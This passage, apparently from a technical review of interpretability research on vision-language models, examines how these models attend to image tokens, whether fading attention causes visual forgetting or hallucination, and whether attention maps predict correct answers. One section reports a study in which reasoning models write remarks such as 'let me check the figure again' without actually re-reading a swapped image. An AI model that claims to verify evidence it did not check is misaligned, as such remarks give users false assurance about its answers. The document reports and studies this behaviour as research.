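Salazar and colleagues never patched the template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. These tokens come after the question, so some information could pass from the image through them to the last token, and the experiment would count it as direct. The recognition result therefore rules out the words of the question as the deciding source, but not every intermediate token.

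Patching also tests which source determines the answer when the two disagree. In normal use they agree, and the model might draw on both, so the source that determines the answer in a conflict may not be indispensable. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* gives an example from the original DeepStack model, which receives an image at the input and again, at higher resolution, in its first few layers. Recolouring an object only in the copies added in those layers changed 63 per cent of the answers about its colour, compared with 5 per cent for recolouring it only at the input. But on a set of questions about the attributes of objects, removing either source lowered accuracy by at most 3.45 points.

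Qwen3-VL has a similar design, which adds features from the vision encoder to the image tokens after each of the first three layers. A patch to the image tokens in one of these layers can therefore be mixed with features from the original picture. This probably matters little for simple recognition, since recolouring an object only in the added features changed none of the colour answers from Qwen3-VL-8B or Qwen3-VL-32B.

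A model may also use both routes to answer a single question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of one square, identified by its position relative to another. They then replaced only the last token's vector with the one from a run with different colours and a different direction in the question.

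Suppose the original run asks about the red square on the left, and the other run asks about the square on the right, which is black in that run's picture but blue in the original. Up to layer 19, the patch had no effect and the model answered "red". At layers 20 to 22, the patch changed the answer to "blue", and from layer 23 on, to "black". So the last token first held the position of the relevant square and then retrieved its colour. Salazar's group read this as evidence that the last token gets the colour directly from the image tokens. That is plausible, but the patch doesn't show where the colour came from, and the position could have reached the last token through the question.

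### When one route is cut, the other can take over

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the question tokens hold enough information to answer without the image tokens. They replaced the image with random noise but gave the question tokens the vectors from a run with the real image. They also ran three knockouts on ordinary images, blocking each connection in all layers. The last three columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

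| Task and images | Accuracy with a noise image and the original question vectors | Last token cut off from image | Question tokens cut off from image | Last token cut off from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
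| Localisation, synthetic | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

With only the question tokens available, the model still named the object in 81.9 per cent of the photographs it had originally recognised, compared with 9.6 per cent without any image. So the question tokens already contained the object's identity, even though they had not affected the answer when they conflicted with the image tokens. Salazar's group call the text-mediated route a fallback that the model can use when the direct route is unavailable.

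When the task was localising shapes, accuracy was 100 per cent because it counted only the four permitted answers, and the correct one always ranked highest among them. The restoration score was only 0.08 because the model's most probable word in 399 of 400 cases was "center", which was not a permitted answer and left little probability for the correct one.

The patching experiment shows that recognition uses the direct route from the image to the last token. The knockouts alone would have been badly misleading, because blocking that route did no harm to recognition. Knockout shows whether a model can answer without a connection, while patching comes closer to showing what the model relies on when nothing is blocked. Osaka and colleagues likewise warn that an unchanged score in their own knockouts does not show that image information is absent or unused.

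The figures also suggest that the model can partly fall back on another route when the one through the question is blocked. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, accuracy on the synthetic spatial relations fell only from 100 to 89.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without the image, although patching had indicated that this task relied almost entirely on the text-mediated route. For photographs, accuracy fell from 85.1 to 50.2 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent without the image. The last token may have attended directly to the image tokens, or the template tokens may have supplied the information. The template tokens may also explain why blocking the last token's attention to the question did so little harm, since they could still pass information from the question to the last token.

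LLaVA-1.5 fits this account less well. Patching indicated that it also recognises shapes by the direct route. But when its question tokens could not attend to the image, accuracy dropped from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no image, even though the last token could still attend to every patch. As with the 0 that Kaduri and colleagues found for image descriptions, the last token may depend on question tokens that have processed the image, or the knockout may have disrupted the model.

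Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, describe a similar redundancy in seven models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly for a clear image but wrongly for a blurred, noisy or dark version, and copied vectors from the clear run into the degraded one. Up to a certain layer, which varied between models, restoring the image tokens often brought back the correct answer. In later layers, restoring all the tokens after the image worked better.

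The layers in between form what Bhutani and colleagues call a redundancy band, where restoring either group is enough, so showing that one group suffices doesn't show that the model needs it. Their second group includes the last token as well as the question, so the band shows that information exists in two places but not which route it took.

### What low direct attention can mean

An attention map drawn from the last token shows only what that token reads directly from the image. If Qwen3-VL-4B's answer is that a dog is to the left of a chair, the map may show little attention to the image even though the photograph determined the answer. Finding which parts of the image the model used would require a map drawn from the question tokens, in the layers before the information leaves the image tokens.

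For an open recognition question, the last token usually reads the image directly, so a dark attention map is more surprising. The model may still have used the image, because the question tokens can supply the object's name if the last token doesn't read it from the image. A bright patch also doesn't show that the last token had to read it, since Qwen3-VL-4B recognised objects just as well when its last token couldn't read the image.

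Attempts to improve models by increasing the last token's attention to the image change only the direct route. Salazar and colleagues suggest that intervening between the image and the question, or between the question and the last token, may be more useful. In some cases the direct route seems to lower accuracy. Cutting it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on localisation in photographs by 3.6 points, and raised InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy on one of the two sets of photographs from 27.6 to 41.2 per cent.

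All these experiments examine how the model chooses a single word. When a model reasons in writing first, the words it writes may also need to attend to the image. Osaka and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost accuracy on counting questions when the tokens of its written reasoning could not attend to the image, but the same block did not harm its immediate answers. The instruction to reason did not cause the loss, because the model lost no accuracy when it received that instruction but had to answer at once. On synthetic pictures, the loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens, and it was small if the block began after 64. A model that attends little to the image at the end of a long answer may therefore have needed the image earlier.

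## Does low attention to the image mean that visual information is lost?

Low attention to the image can occur in four situations, and visual information is lost in only one of them. The information may already have moved to other tokens. One token may not need to attend to the image because another token gets the same information from it. The attention weights may be small but still pass on enough information to affect the answer. Or the information may be lost, so that the answer no longer depends on what the image shows.

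*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces how vision-language models reach verdicts about safety, using pairs of images that lead to different verdicts. When the last token could not attend to the image in any layer, at least 92 per cent of the difference between the verdicts remained. When the text after the image could not attend to it, only 24 to 56 per cent remained. This suggests that visual information had already moved into that text, so an attention map drawn from the last token could show no attention to the image with little effect on the verdict.

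*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives an example of redundancy in a model that writes several answers in a row, separated by commas. Blocking one answer's token from attending to the image left the next answer unchanged in 91 per cent of cases. Blocking the comma instead left it unchanged in 99 per cent, but blocking both did so in only 18 per cent. Either token can get the necessary information from the image, so testing only one of them would have made its attention to the image seem unimportant.

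The best evidence that image tokens with small attention weights can matter comes from *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The study measured an image token's contribution by setting the last prompt token's attention weight on it to zero, leaving the other weights unchanged, and measuring how much the attention output changed. When the model kept only the ten image tokens with the highest weights in a middle layer, it scored 25.4 on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions. When it kept about ten tokens chosen by their effect on the output, it scored 31.9, roughly the same as with all 576 (31.2). Some of the patches the model needed were therefore not among those with the largest weights.

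Visual information can be lost before the language model attends to anything. *InCue* (2026) reports that strengthening attention to the relevant region hardly helps when the object is extremely small, because the image tokens no longer contain the detail. This loss happens mainly when the image is represented by few tokens, such as 576. In other failures, the model attended to the right place but still gave the typical answer, for instance that a fire hydrant is red.

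Blocking the remaining attention to the image can't show whether visual information has moved or been lost, since the answer would stay the same in both cases. The answer still depends on the picture the model saw at the start only if the information has moved.

It also matters where attention to the image is low. Attention can decline with depth, from the early layers to the late ones, while the model computes a single token, or with length, from the first word of an answer to the last. These two declines are separate. A model might make no use of the image after layer 25 for any word, and still use it in layer 12 for the 300th word.

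### Early layers and the merging control

In LLaVA-1.5's first layers, Fan and colleagues found that the same patches got the most attention whether the question asked what colour a dog was or whether there was a scooter. They then stopped text tokens from attending to the most-attended tenth of image tokens in layers 1 and 2. The model's score on GQA stayed at 62.0, and its scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. Masking the other nine tenths instead lowered the average over the four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 72.6 to 71.5. Masking either half of the image tokens lowered the score by at most 0.2 points.

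Yet blocking all attention from text to image in these two layers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41. Redundancy could explain this if any sizeable subset of patches is enough. But blocking attention also increases the remaining attention weights, and that change alone might lower the score.

Fan and colleagues separated the two explanations with a control they call attention merging. It adds up all the weight that a text token *i* gives to the set of image tokens *V* and puts it on one randomly chosen image token *k*:

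$$\alpha'_{ik}=\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_{ij},\qquad \alpha'_{ij}=0\ \text{ for every other image token } j$$

Suppose a question token gives 0.60 of its attention to the image and 0.40 to the text. Knockout removes the 0.60 and multiplies every text weight by 2.5. Merging leaves the text weights unchanged and places the whole 0.60 on a single patch, so the question token receives very little information about the rest of the image.

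Merging in layers 1 and 2 left the GQA score at 61.98, the same as the intact model's. In layers 1 to 7, the score was 57.18 with blocking and 61.51 with merging. So most of the damage from blocking early layers came from the disturbance it caused rather than from missing information. Nearly all of the damage seems to come from the first layer. Blocking attention to the image there lowered the average score from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered the score by only half a point, apparently because the system prompt could absorb the attention.

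This casts doubt on some of the knockout results in the previous section. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used plain knockout to cut the question tokens off from the image in the first few layers of a larger LLaVA-1.5. We don't know how much of the large drop they found would remain with merging, but a good part of it may have been due to disturbance.

Information could still move from image to text in the early layers despite the merging result. The later layers could still read every patch, so the model may have compensated there for what it lost earlier, much as it uses another route when one is blocked. The single remaining patch has also been through the vision encoder and might contain a rough summary of the whole image. One could test this by giving the merged weight to a patch from a different photograph. If the score held up, the content of the patch would not matter.

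### Middle and late layers

The same control gives the opposite result in the middle of the network. Blocking attention from text to image in layers 9 to 15 lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 51.73. Merging keeps the total attention on the image, but it lowered the score further, to 49.42, so here the model was missing information.

The attention weights also distinguish relevant patches from irrelevant ones in these layers. Masking the most attended tenth of image tokens lowered the score to 54.09, while masking the least attended tenth left it at 61.93. When Fan and colleagues kept only the most attended 5 per cent of image tokens, the average score across the four benchmarks fell by only 1.3 points. Most patches therefore got little attention in these layers because the questions didn't require them.

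The model no longer needs the image tokens in late layers. Removing all of them from layer 20 onwards lowered the GQA score to 59.13, but removing them from layer 26 onwards left it at 61.91. By layer 26, the text tokens evidently held the visual information the model needed, so low attention to the image after that point is a sign that the information has moved.

How early one can remove the image depends on the task. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested newer models that reason in writing before they answer. They removed all image tokens from the last layers, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers.

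| Test | Image in all layers | Not in the last 5 | Not in the last 10 | Not in the last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 50.9 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| HallusionBench (visual illusions and hallucination) | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |

Removing the image from the last five layers doesn't hurt performance on mathematics, but it slightly hurts performance on the logic puzzles. Removing it from the last ten layers lowered the model's score by 11 points on the puzzles and by only 2 or 3 on the other tests. A rule such as "the image can be removed after two thirds of the layers" would therefore be wrong for some tasks, even within a single model.

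### Short answers and the cache

While a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the prompt normally, then deleted the image tokens from this cache so that the model could not attend to them when generating later tokens.

Deleting the image from all 32 layers of the cache lowered the GQA score from 62.0 to 61.7. Most GQA answers are a single word or a short phrase, and the model chooses the first word before the deletion. The small drop therefore shows only that the model needs little more from the image once it has chosen a one-word answer, not that it barely needs the image at all.

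The open-ended questions of MM-Vet are a better test because their answers are longer. The same deletion lowered the score from 31.2 to 26.1. Deleting the image only from layers 9 to 15 gave 28.3, and deleting it only from layers 26 to 32 gave 31.1. So generated tokens also get information from the image mainly in the middle layers, and longer answers partly depend on the model still having access to the image after the prompt.

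### Why attention fades as an answer grows

Attention to the image falls over a long answer. Sammani and Deligiannis found this in all eight models they tested. The image's share of attention peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the text already written kept rising. The strongest single head also showed the decline, so averaging over heads did not create it.

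The image's share of attention falls as the model writes, which many researchers call visual forgetting. Some of this decline occurs because each new token adds to the number of tokens that share the attention. Suppose that, after exponentiation, the scores of all image tokens add up to 1, those of the prompt text add up to 3, and each written token adds 0.01. Before the model writes anything, the image gets 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, of the attention. After 400 tokens it gets 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 per cent, although no score has changed.

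Comparing the image with the prompt text removes this effect, because the number of prompt tokens stays the same. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that reads long lists of data points off charts. The image's share of total attention fell in all 50 real charts, and its attention relative to the prompt fell in 38 of them. The growing text therefore explains part of the drop, but in most charts the model also shifts its attention away from the image.

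The study also looked at whether lower attention goes with mistakes. On synthetic scatter plots, the model's output sometimes collapsed partway through. The model gave the image 5.8 percentage points less attention when generating points after a collapse began than when generating the points just before it. But at the same position in the output, image attention was practically the same for correct and incorrect points, so it couldn't be used to spot a single wrong value.

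### Does fading attention cause hallucination?

The case that low attention to the image means visual information is lost starts with an experiment by Liu, Zheng and Chen in *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024). They took image descriptions in which a model had mentioned an object that wasn't there. They then removed the image and had the model continue from only the text it had written before that word. Each of the three models they tested produced the same non-existent object again in a substantial share of cases, which they call text inertia.

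The experiment shows that the text alone was enough to produce the word, but not that the model ignored the image the first time, because the image and the text can each be enough to produce the same word. Models would also produce many correct words after the image is deleted. After "a man is walking a dog on a", most models would write "leash" with or without a photograph. To link text inertia to hallucination, an experiment would have to show that models still produce hallucinated words without the image more often than they do correct ones.

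Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared Qwen2.5-VL models with versions trained to reason at length. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception and hallucination, and they gave image tokens less attention, especially in deeper layers. But the training changed a great deal besides attention, so the comparison can't show that lower attention caused the errors.

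A second experiment varied the length of the reasoning within one model. Liu, Xu and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over long reasoning texts and over short ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote. A positive multiple made the reasoning longer. In one example, the model correctly found a gray wall after reasoning of normal length, but missed it and attended less to the image when pushed to reason for longer. Across benchmarks, however, accuracy typically rose with length before it fell, and it was poor when the model had no reasoning content. If fading attention were the main cause of errors, the shortest reasoning should have been the most accurate. The added vector may also affect perception directly, so it is hard to tell whether even the harm from long reasoning comes from lower attention.

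### Removing the image midway

A more direct approach is to remove the image partway through the answer and see what changes. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, using QVQ-72B-Preview on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. They first excluded the 30.9 per cent of questions that the model could answer without the image. They then let the model reason with the image, cut its text off after a certain number of eighths of its length, and had the model finish from that text without the image.

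Accuracy was 43.1 per cent when the image was available throughout and 40.9 per cent when it was removed halfway. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages and forgets the visual evidence.

The experiment shows causally that the image contributed little in the second half of the reasoning, but calling this forgetting is an interpretation. If the first half has already stated the angles and lengths in a diagram, the model can finish the calculation from that text. The 2-point loss would be expected if the model had correctly written down the visual information, but also if it had misread the diagram early and never checked. Accuracy after the image is removed doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

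Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image at fixed points instead, after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. They deleted it from the cache and kept the stored vectors of the text, which may hold image information that the words don't express. Sun and colleagues had the model process its text again without the image, so only the words themselves could help. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

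| Model and test | Never removed | After 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

On HallusionBench, the model got the visual information it needed within 50 tokens, but removing the image that early seriously hurt performance on mathematics and logic. Sammani and Deligiannis consider removing it after about 200 tokens the best compromise between accuracy and memory use.

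The scores for late removal are inflated because many answers had already ended. The study reports the average share of the prompt's tokens that removal saved, counting zero for any answer that finished before the removal or grew longer than the original. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HallusionBench, the saving was 53.5 per cent with removal after 50 tokens but only 1.3 per cent after 200, when there was almost nothing left to test. For Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, the saving at 200 tokens was still 37.5 per cent, so many answers were unfinished, and accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Apparently, long answers can still depend on the image well after attention to it has peaked.

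### Phrases that claim to look again

Models that reason in writing often produce remarks such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the models actually do so. They built 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, they replaced that image with the other, added a remark about checking the image, and let the model continue. A model that looked again should have noticed the change.

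Most of the time the models did not. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly in normal use and 34.1 per cent after the swap. The version without training for long reasoning fell less, from 81.1 to 61.3 per cent. Neither image in a pair was much harder than the other. Results were about the same when the image was swapped where the model had written such a remark by itself (35.3 per cent for the Thinking version). The more of the old reasoning the model kept, the less often it answered correctly.

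But the information about the new image was not lost. When the request to look again came in a new user message, with all the old reasoning still in place, the Thinking version's accuracy rose to 85.4 per cent. The model could read the new image, but did not do so while continuing its own text.

Shi and colleagues attribute the 51-point gap in accuracy to attention. In layer 55, the model's attention to the image rose by 1.07 percentage points after its own remark and by 2.21 after the user's message. But much of the difference between these increases comes from different starting levels. Attention afterwards was 2.41 and 2.85 per cent, and in layer 57 it was 1.20 and 1.21 per cent. Such similar levels can hardly explain the gap in accuracy. It probably depends more on what information the model extracts from the image, or how it weighs this against its earlier text, than on the amount of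 attention.

Like causal patching, the swap shows which source the model relies on when the two conflict, a situation that doesn't occur in normal use. Relying on the text is harmless if the model's first reading was right, but if it was wrong, the remark about checking gives readers false assurance.

### Attention rises on the words that need the image

Attention to the image can fall on average as a model generates its answer but still rise at particular tokens. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) grouped generated tokens by their role in the answer, not only by their position. They gave models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then give the numerical answer in a fixed format.

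Attention to the image was moderate during the introductory words, peaked when the model predicted the fruit's name, and dropped for the arithmetic. Attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. When the instruction reversed the order of the two tasks, the order of the peaks also reversed. When both questions were about the same chart, attention to the image rose twice, once for each answer. Attention to the text already written increased throughout, as in the other studies.

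Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image at particular moments. In one version, they cut off only the token used to predict the next word. In the other, they also cut off all earlier text tokens, so that these could not pass on image information. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model named the fruit correctly.

| Model | No block | Fruit's name: only the current token | Fruit's name: all text tokens | Introductory words: all text tokens |
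|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

This is good causal evidence that the models needed the image when they chose the name, because the same block a few words earlier did no harm. In the two larger models, accuracy was higher when only the current token was cut off, which suggests that other text tokens could supply part of the information.

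Some of the drop may still come from the blocking disturbing the model. The blocked models often answered that there was no fruit, and a smaller model (LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B) answered with words from the puzzle, as in "fruit in the image is money". Such answers would be surprising from a model that merely had to guess. Merging the attention onto a single patch at the critical word, as Fan and colleagues did across layers, would show how much of the drop is due to missing information.

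These results are compatible with the fading curves. The replies about fruit were at most 25 tokens long and those about charts at most 128, while the loss in Sammani and Deligiannis's experiments became small only around token 200. A long mathematical argument may also contain fewer words that depend on the image as it goes on. An average at position 300 would then mix many words that don't need the image with a few that do, so a low average wouldn't show whether the model looked at the image when it needed to.

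### Raising attention to the image

The most direct test of whether low attention to the image causes errors is to raise it, which should reduce errors if it does. The results depend on how much, when and where researchers raise it.

Liu, Zheng and Chen increased the attention scores of all image tokens while the model wrote. For a score *s* before the softmax, they used

$$s'=s+a\,|s|$$

where *a* sets the strength. They also lowered the probability of words that the model would choose without the image. With *a* = 0.5, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a non-existent object fell from 46.6 to 24.8 per cent.

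Most of this improvement seems to come from the higher attention scores. With the same correction for words favoured by text alone but *a* = 0.1, the rate was 47.4 per cent, no better than before. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more attention to the image can reduce hallucination in long descriptions. At *a* = 0.6 the rate fell to 7.8 per cent, but partly because the model said less. The F1 score, which also rewards mentioning objects that are present, dropped from 75.9 to 62.6. At *a* = 0.5 it was still 74.7, so most of the improvement at that setting did not come from saying less.

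*PAINT* (2025) objects that the method boosts all image tokens regardless of importance and can amplify noise. The formula supports this objection, since it can boost a low-scoring patch more than a high-scoring one. With *a* = 0.5, a patch with a score of 2 moves to 3, which multiplies its weight by 2.7 before normalisation. A patch with a score of −4, which the head had treated as irrelevant, moves to −2, and its weight grows by a factor of 7.4.

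When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image in every layer and head after the swap, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 54.8 per cent, a little under half of what it had lost. Attention to the image therefore affects whether the model corrects itself, although the attention totals they measured explain little of the effect of a user's message.

Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of boosting attention depends on when it is done. They showed models a picture with a caption that got one spatial relation wrong, and asked the models to state both the relation in the image and the one in the caption. In one condition, they boosted attention to the image throughout the answer. In the other, they boosted attention to the image only at the first word of the image's relation, and to the caption only at the first word of the caption's relation. The figures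 are the percentages of answers that got both relations right.

| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Image and caption boosted when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

The constant boost did harm partly because half of the task was to read the caption. It was also far stronger than in the other experiments, multiplying the image's share of attention by 11 to 13. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, even the answers about the image got worse. The timed boost requires knowing in advance which source each word will depend on. That was possible here because the answer had a fixed form, but in open conversation a system would first have to predict when each source is needed.

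Another remedy is to show the image again. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on reasoning texts in which the image reappears halfway through, and inserted a compressed copy of the image again during use. The model averaged 43.2 across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3 after ordinary training on their reasoning data and 41.4 after the special training but without the image reinserted during use.

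These gains could occur even if the model had lost no information from the first copy. A copy inserted halfway comes after the question and the reasoning so far, so its tokens can attend to both, which the original image tokens can't. This lets the model process the image again in light of the problem. The crops that Zhang and colleagues inserted at uncertain steps have the same advantage, and they also show the cropped region in more detail.

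Other researchers train models to keep using the image without inserting it again. *Remember-R1* (2026) supervises the use of visual evidence along the original reasoning, and notes that processing the image repeatedly takes extra computation and memory and can break up the reasoning. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, select the points where the model's next-word prediction is least certain. (These "reflection anchors" are not anchor tokens in this report's sense.) At each point, they compare the model's predictions over the next few words with and without the image, and reward a larger difference.

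Gong and colleagues report higher accuracy than with standard training. But their reward doesn't distinguish between a model that ignored the image and one that has already written down everything relevant from it correctly. In both cases, hiding the image changes the model's predictions very little, so the reward is small.

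## Can an attention map show what an answer was based on, or whether it is right?

People may use an attention map to judge whether the bright regions mattered to the answer or whether the answer is likely to be right, but these are separate questions. A model can depend on the right part of a photograph and still misread it, or answer correctly when the brightest patch had nothing to do with the answer.

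### Are answers more often right when the map is sharp?

Mann and colleagues tested this with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They pooled 3,090 cases, made up of 1,000 questions from POPE about whether an object is present, 2,000 about counts and positions, and 90 open-ended ones. For each case, they averaged the attention on the image over all heads and answer tokens, layer by layer, and rescaled it so that the shares *m<sub>s</sub>* of the patches added up to 1. They measured how spread out the attention was by its entropy:

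$$H=-\sum_s m_s\ln m_s$$

Attention spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches has an entropy of 6.36, compared with 1.39 when it is spread evenly over four. A second measure was the number of separate clusters formed by the most attended patches, which together held 30 per cent of the attention.

Neither measure was related to correctness. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy.

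Pooling different kinds of questions could hide a real relationship, because a focused map suits some questions better than others. In 22 per cent of the correct cases that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. But on POPE, where every question is about one object, the two measures still did no better than guessing for any model.

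Attention maps contain some information about correctness, though not in a form a person could see. A network trained on LLaVA-1.5's maps from all 32 layers reached an AUROC (the AUC used earlier, applied here to telling correct answers from wrong ones) of 0.725 on POPE. A classifier using the residual-stream vector from a single layer reached 0.956.

Several caveats apply to this gap. The 0.956 score comes from the best layer, and a linear classifier on the last layer reached only 0.620, less than the attention network. The attention network had 18,432 inputs, but the POPE set has only 1,000 questions, so the network might do better with more data. In PaliGemma, the best single-layer classifier reached 0.738. In three of six comparisons on two other benchmarks, VQAv2 and TextVQA, the models' confidence in their answers predicted correctness better than the classifier did.

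In all three models, agreement among repeated answers to the same question predicted fairly well whether the answer was right. Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the score, which gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on POPE. When all ten agreed, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time.

*AnswerMap* builds its map from yes/no questions about strips of the image, and this map separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the shape of attention did. Of Qwen3-VL-4B's 4,006 answers on POPE that an object was present, 223 were wrong. The highest value on the map separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833. The map's values are themselves answers from the model, so the method is more like questioning the model repeatedly than reading an attention map.

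*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same study as the earlier paper, so it doesn't independently replicate the finding about sharpness. It shares all seven of the earlier paper's authors and adds two, and it has the same code, the same 3,090 cases and the same main figures. The two versions don't agree on every number. For PaliGemma on the open-ended questions, the single-layer classifier's AUROC is 0.834 in the earlier paper and 0.738 in the later one.

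The study measured how concentrated attention was, but not which parts of the image it fell on. Attention spread evenly over four patches has an entropy of 1.39 whether the patches show a dog or a blank wall. Because the maps included every head and kept the sinks, a few sinks alone could have made a map look sharp. The near-zero correlation is therefore good evidence that a sharp map is not a reason to trust an answer, but it doesn't show whether attention to the right object makes a correct answer more likely.

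A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. In one of their examples, PaliGemma was given an image of a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The red collar was clearly visible, and the model's attention formed a single tight cluster on the dog, with an entropy of 0.321, but the model answered "No".

### Finding the evidence and still answering wrongly

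In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention inside and outside boxes that people had drawn around the part of each image containing the answer to a question. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly. In later layers, patches inside the box received much more attention than other patches, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

The layers that located the evidence best were near the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32) but closer to the end of Qwen2.5-VL-32B (seven layers between 49 and 56 of 64). The LLaVA layers are close to the middle layers in which Fan and colleagues found that the model depended on the image most.

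To locate the evidence for a new question, Liu and colleagues averaged attention over the best tenth of a model's layers and filtered out isolated bright patches. On four tests that require reading text in documents and photographs, a patch inside the box around the evidence outranked one outside it 79 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50 per cent. But if ten of 576 patches contained the evidence, then even in the best model, an evidence patch would on average rank below about 85 of the 566 others.

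The paper's title calls this pattern "seeing", which is an interpretation. Attention to a sign doesn't show that the model could read it. If the print is too small, the image tokens may not contain the letters, as *InCue* found for very small objects.

A second experiment is more informative on this point. Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of the image that had received little attention and asked the question again. They multiplied each pixel by

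$$0.5+0.5\,e$$

where *e* is the smoothed attention score at that place, between 0 and 1. A region with no attention lost half its brightness and a region with the highest score stayed the same. The edit adds no detail to the image, so if the answer improves, the model must have been able to read the evidence.

Accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, and by up to 11.1 points. But only four of the models used their own attention for the edit. Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so these models received images edited according to the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the 11.1 points with edits based on this stronger model's attention. Without the edits, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 38.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.4 per cent.

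The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points in accuracy. Some of this gain could be due to the prompt, which now included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. Liu and colleagues did not report testing this instruction with the unedited image. However, a different instruction, to focus on the relevant evidence, changed these models' accuracy by less than a point when given with the unedited image, so the wording probably explains little of the gain.

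The gains are decent evidence that models sometimes find readable information in an image but fail to use it. They also suggest that this failure causes a minority of errors, at least if we count only the errors that highlighting can fix. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 26.6 per cent of the questions wrongly before the edit and 21.6 per cent afterwards. The remaining errors could have many causes, including unreadable text and attention to the wrong place.

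In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) give examples of two of these failures from a spot-the-difference task. They showed models pairs of photographs that were identical except for a changed colour or a missing or moved object. In some cases, attention missed the altered region and the model apparently guessed. In others, attention was on the right region, but the model described the change wrongly. They do not count how often each failure occurred.

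Mann and colleagues provide the closest thing to a count of how often a model attends to the right object but still answers wrongly. They examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers on POPE. In about 15 per cent, attention clustered tightly on the relevant object, as when the model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. Many of the other wrong answers may also have involved some attention to the right object, because the 15 per cent includes only cases with sharp maps.

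### The few heads that locate objects

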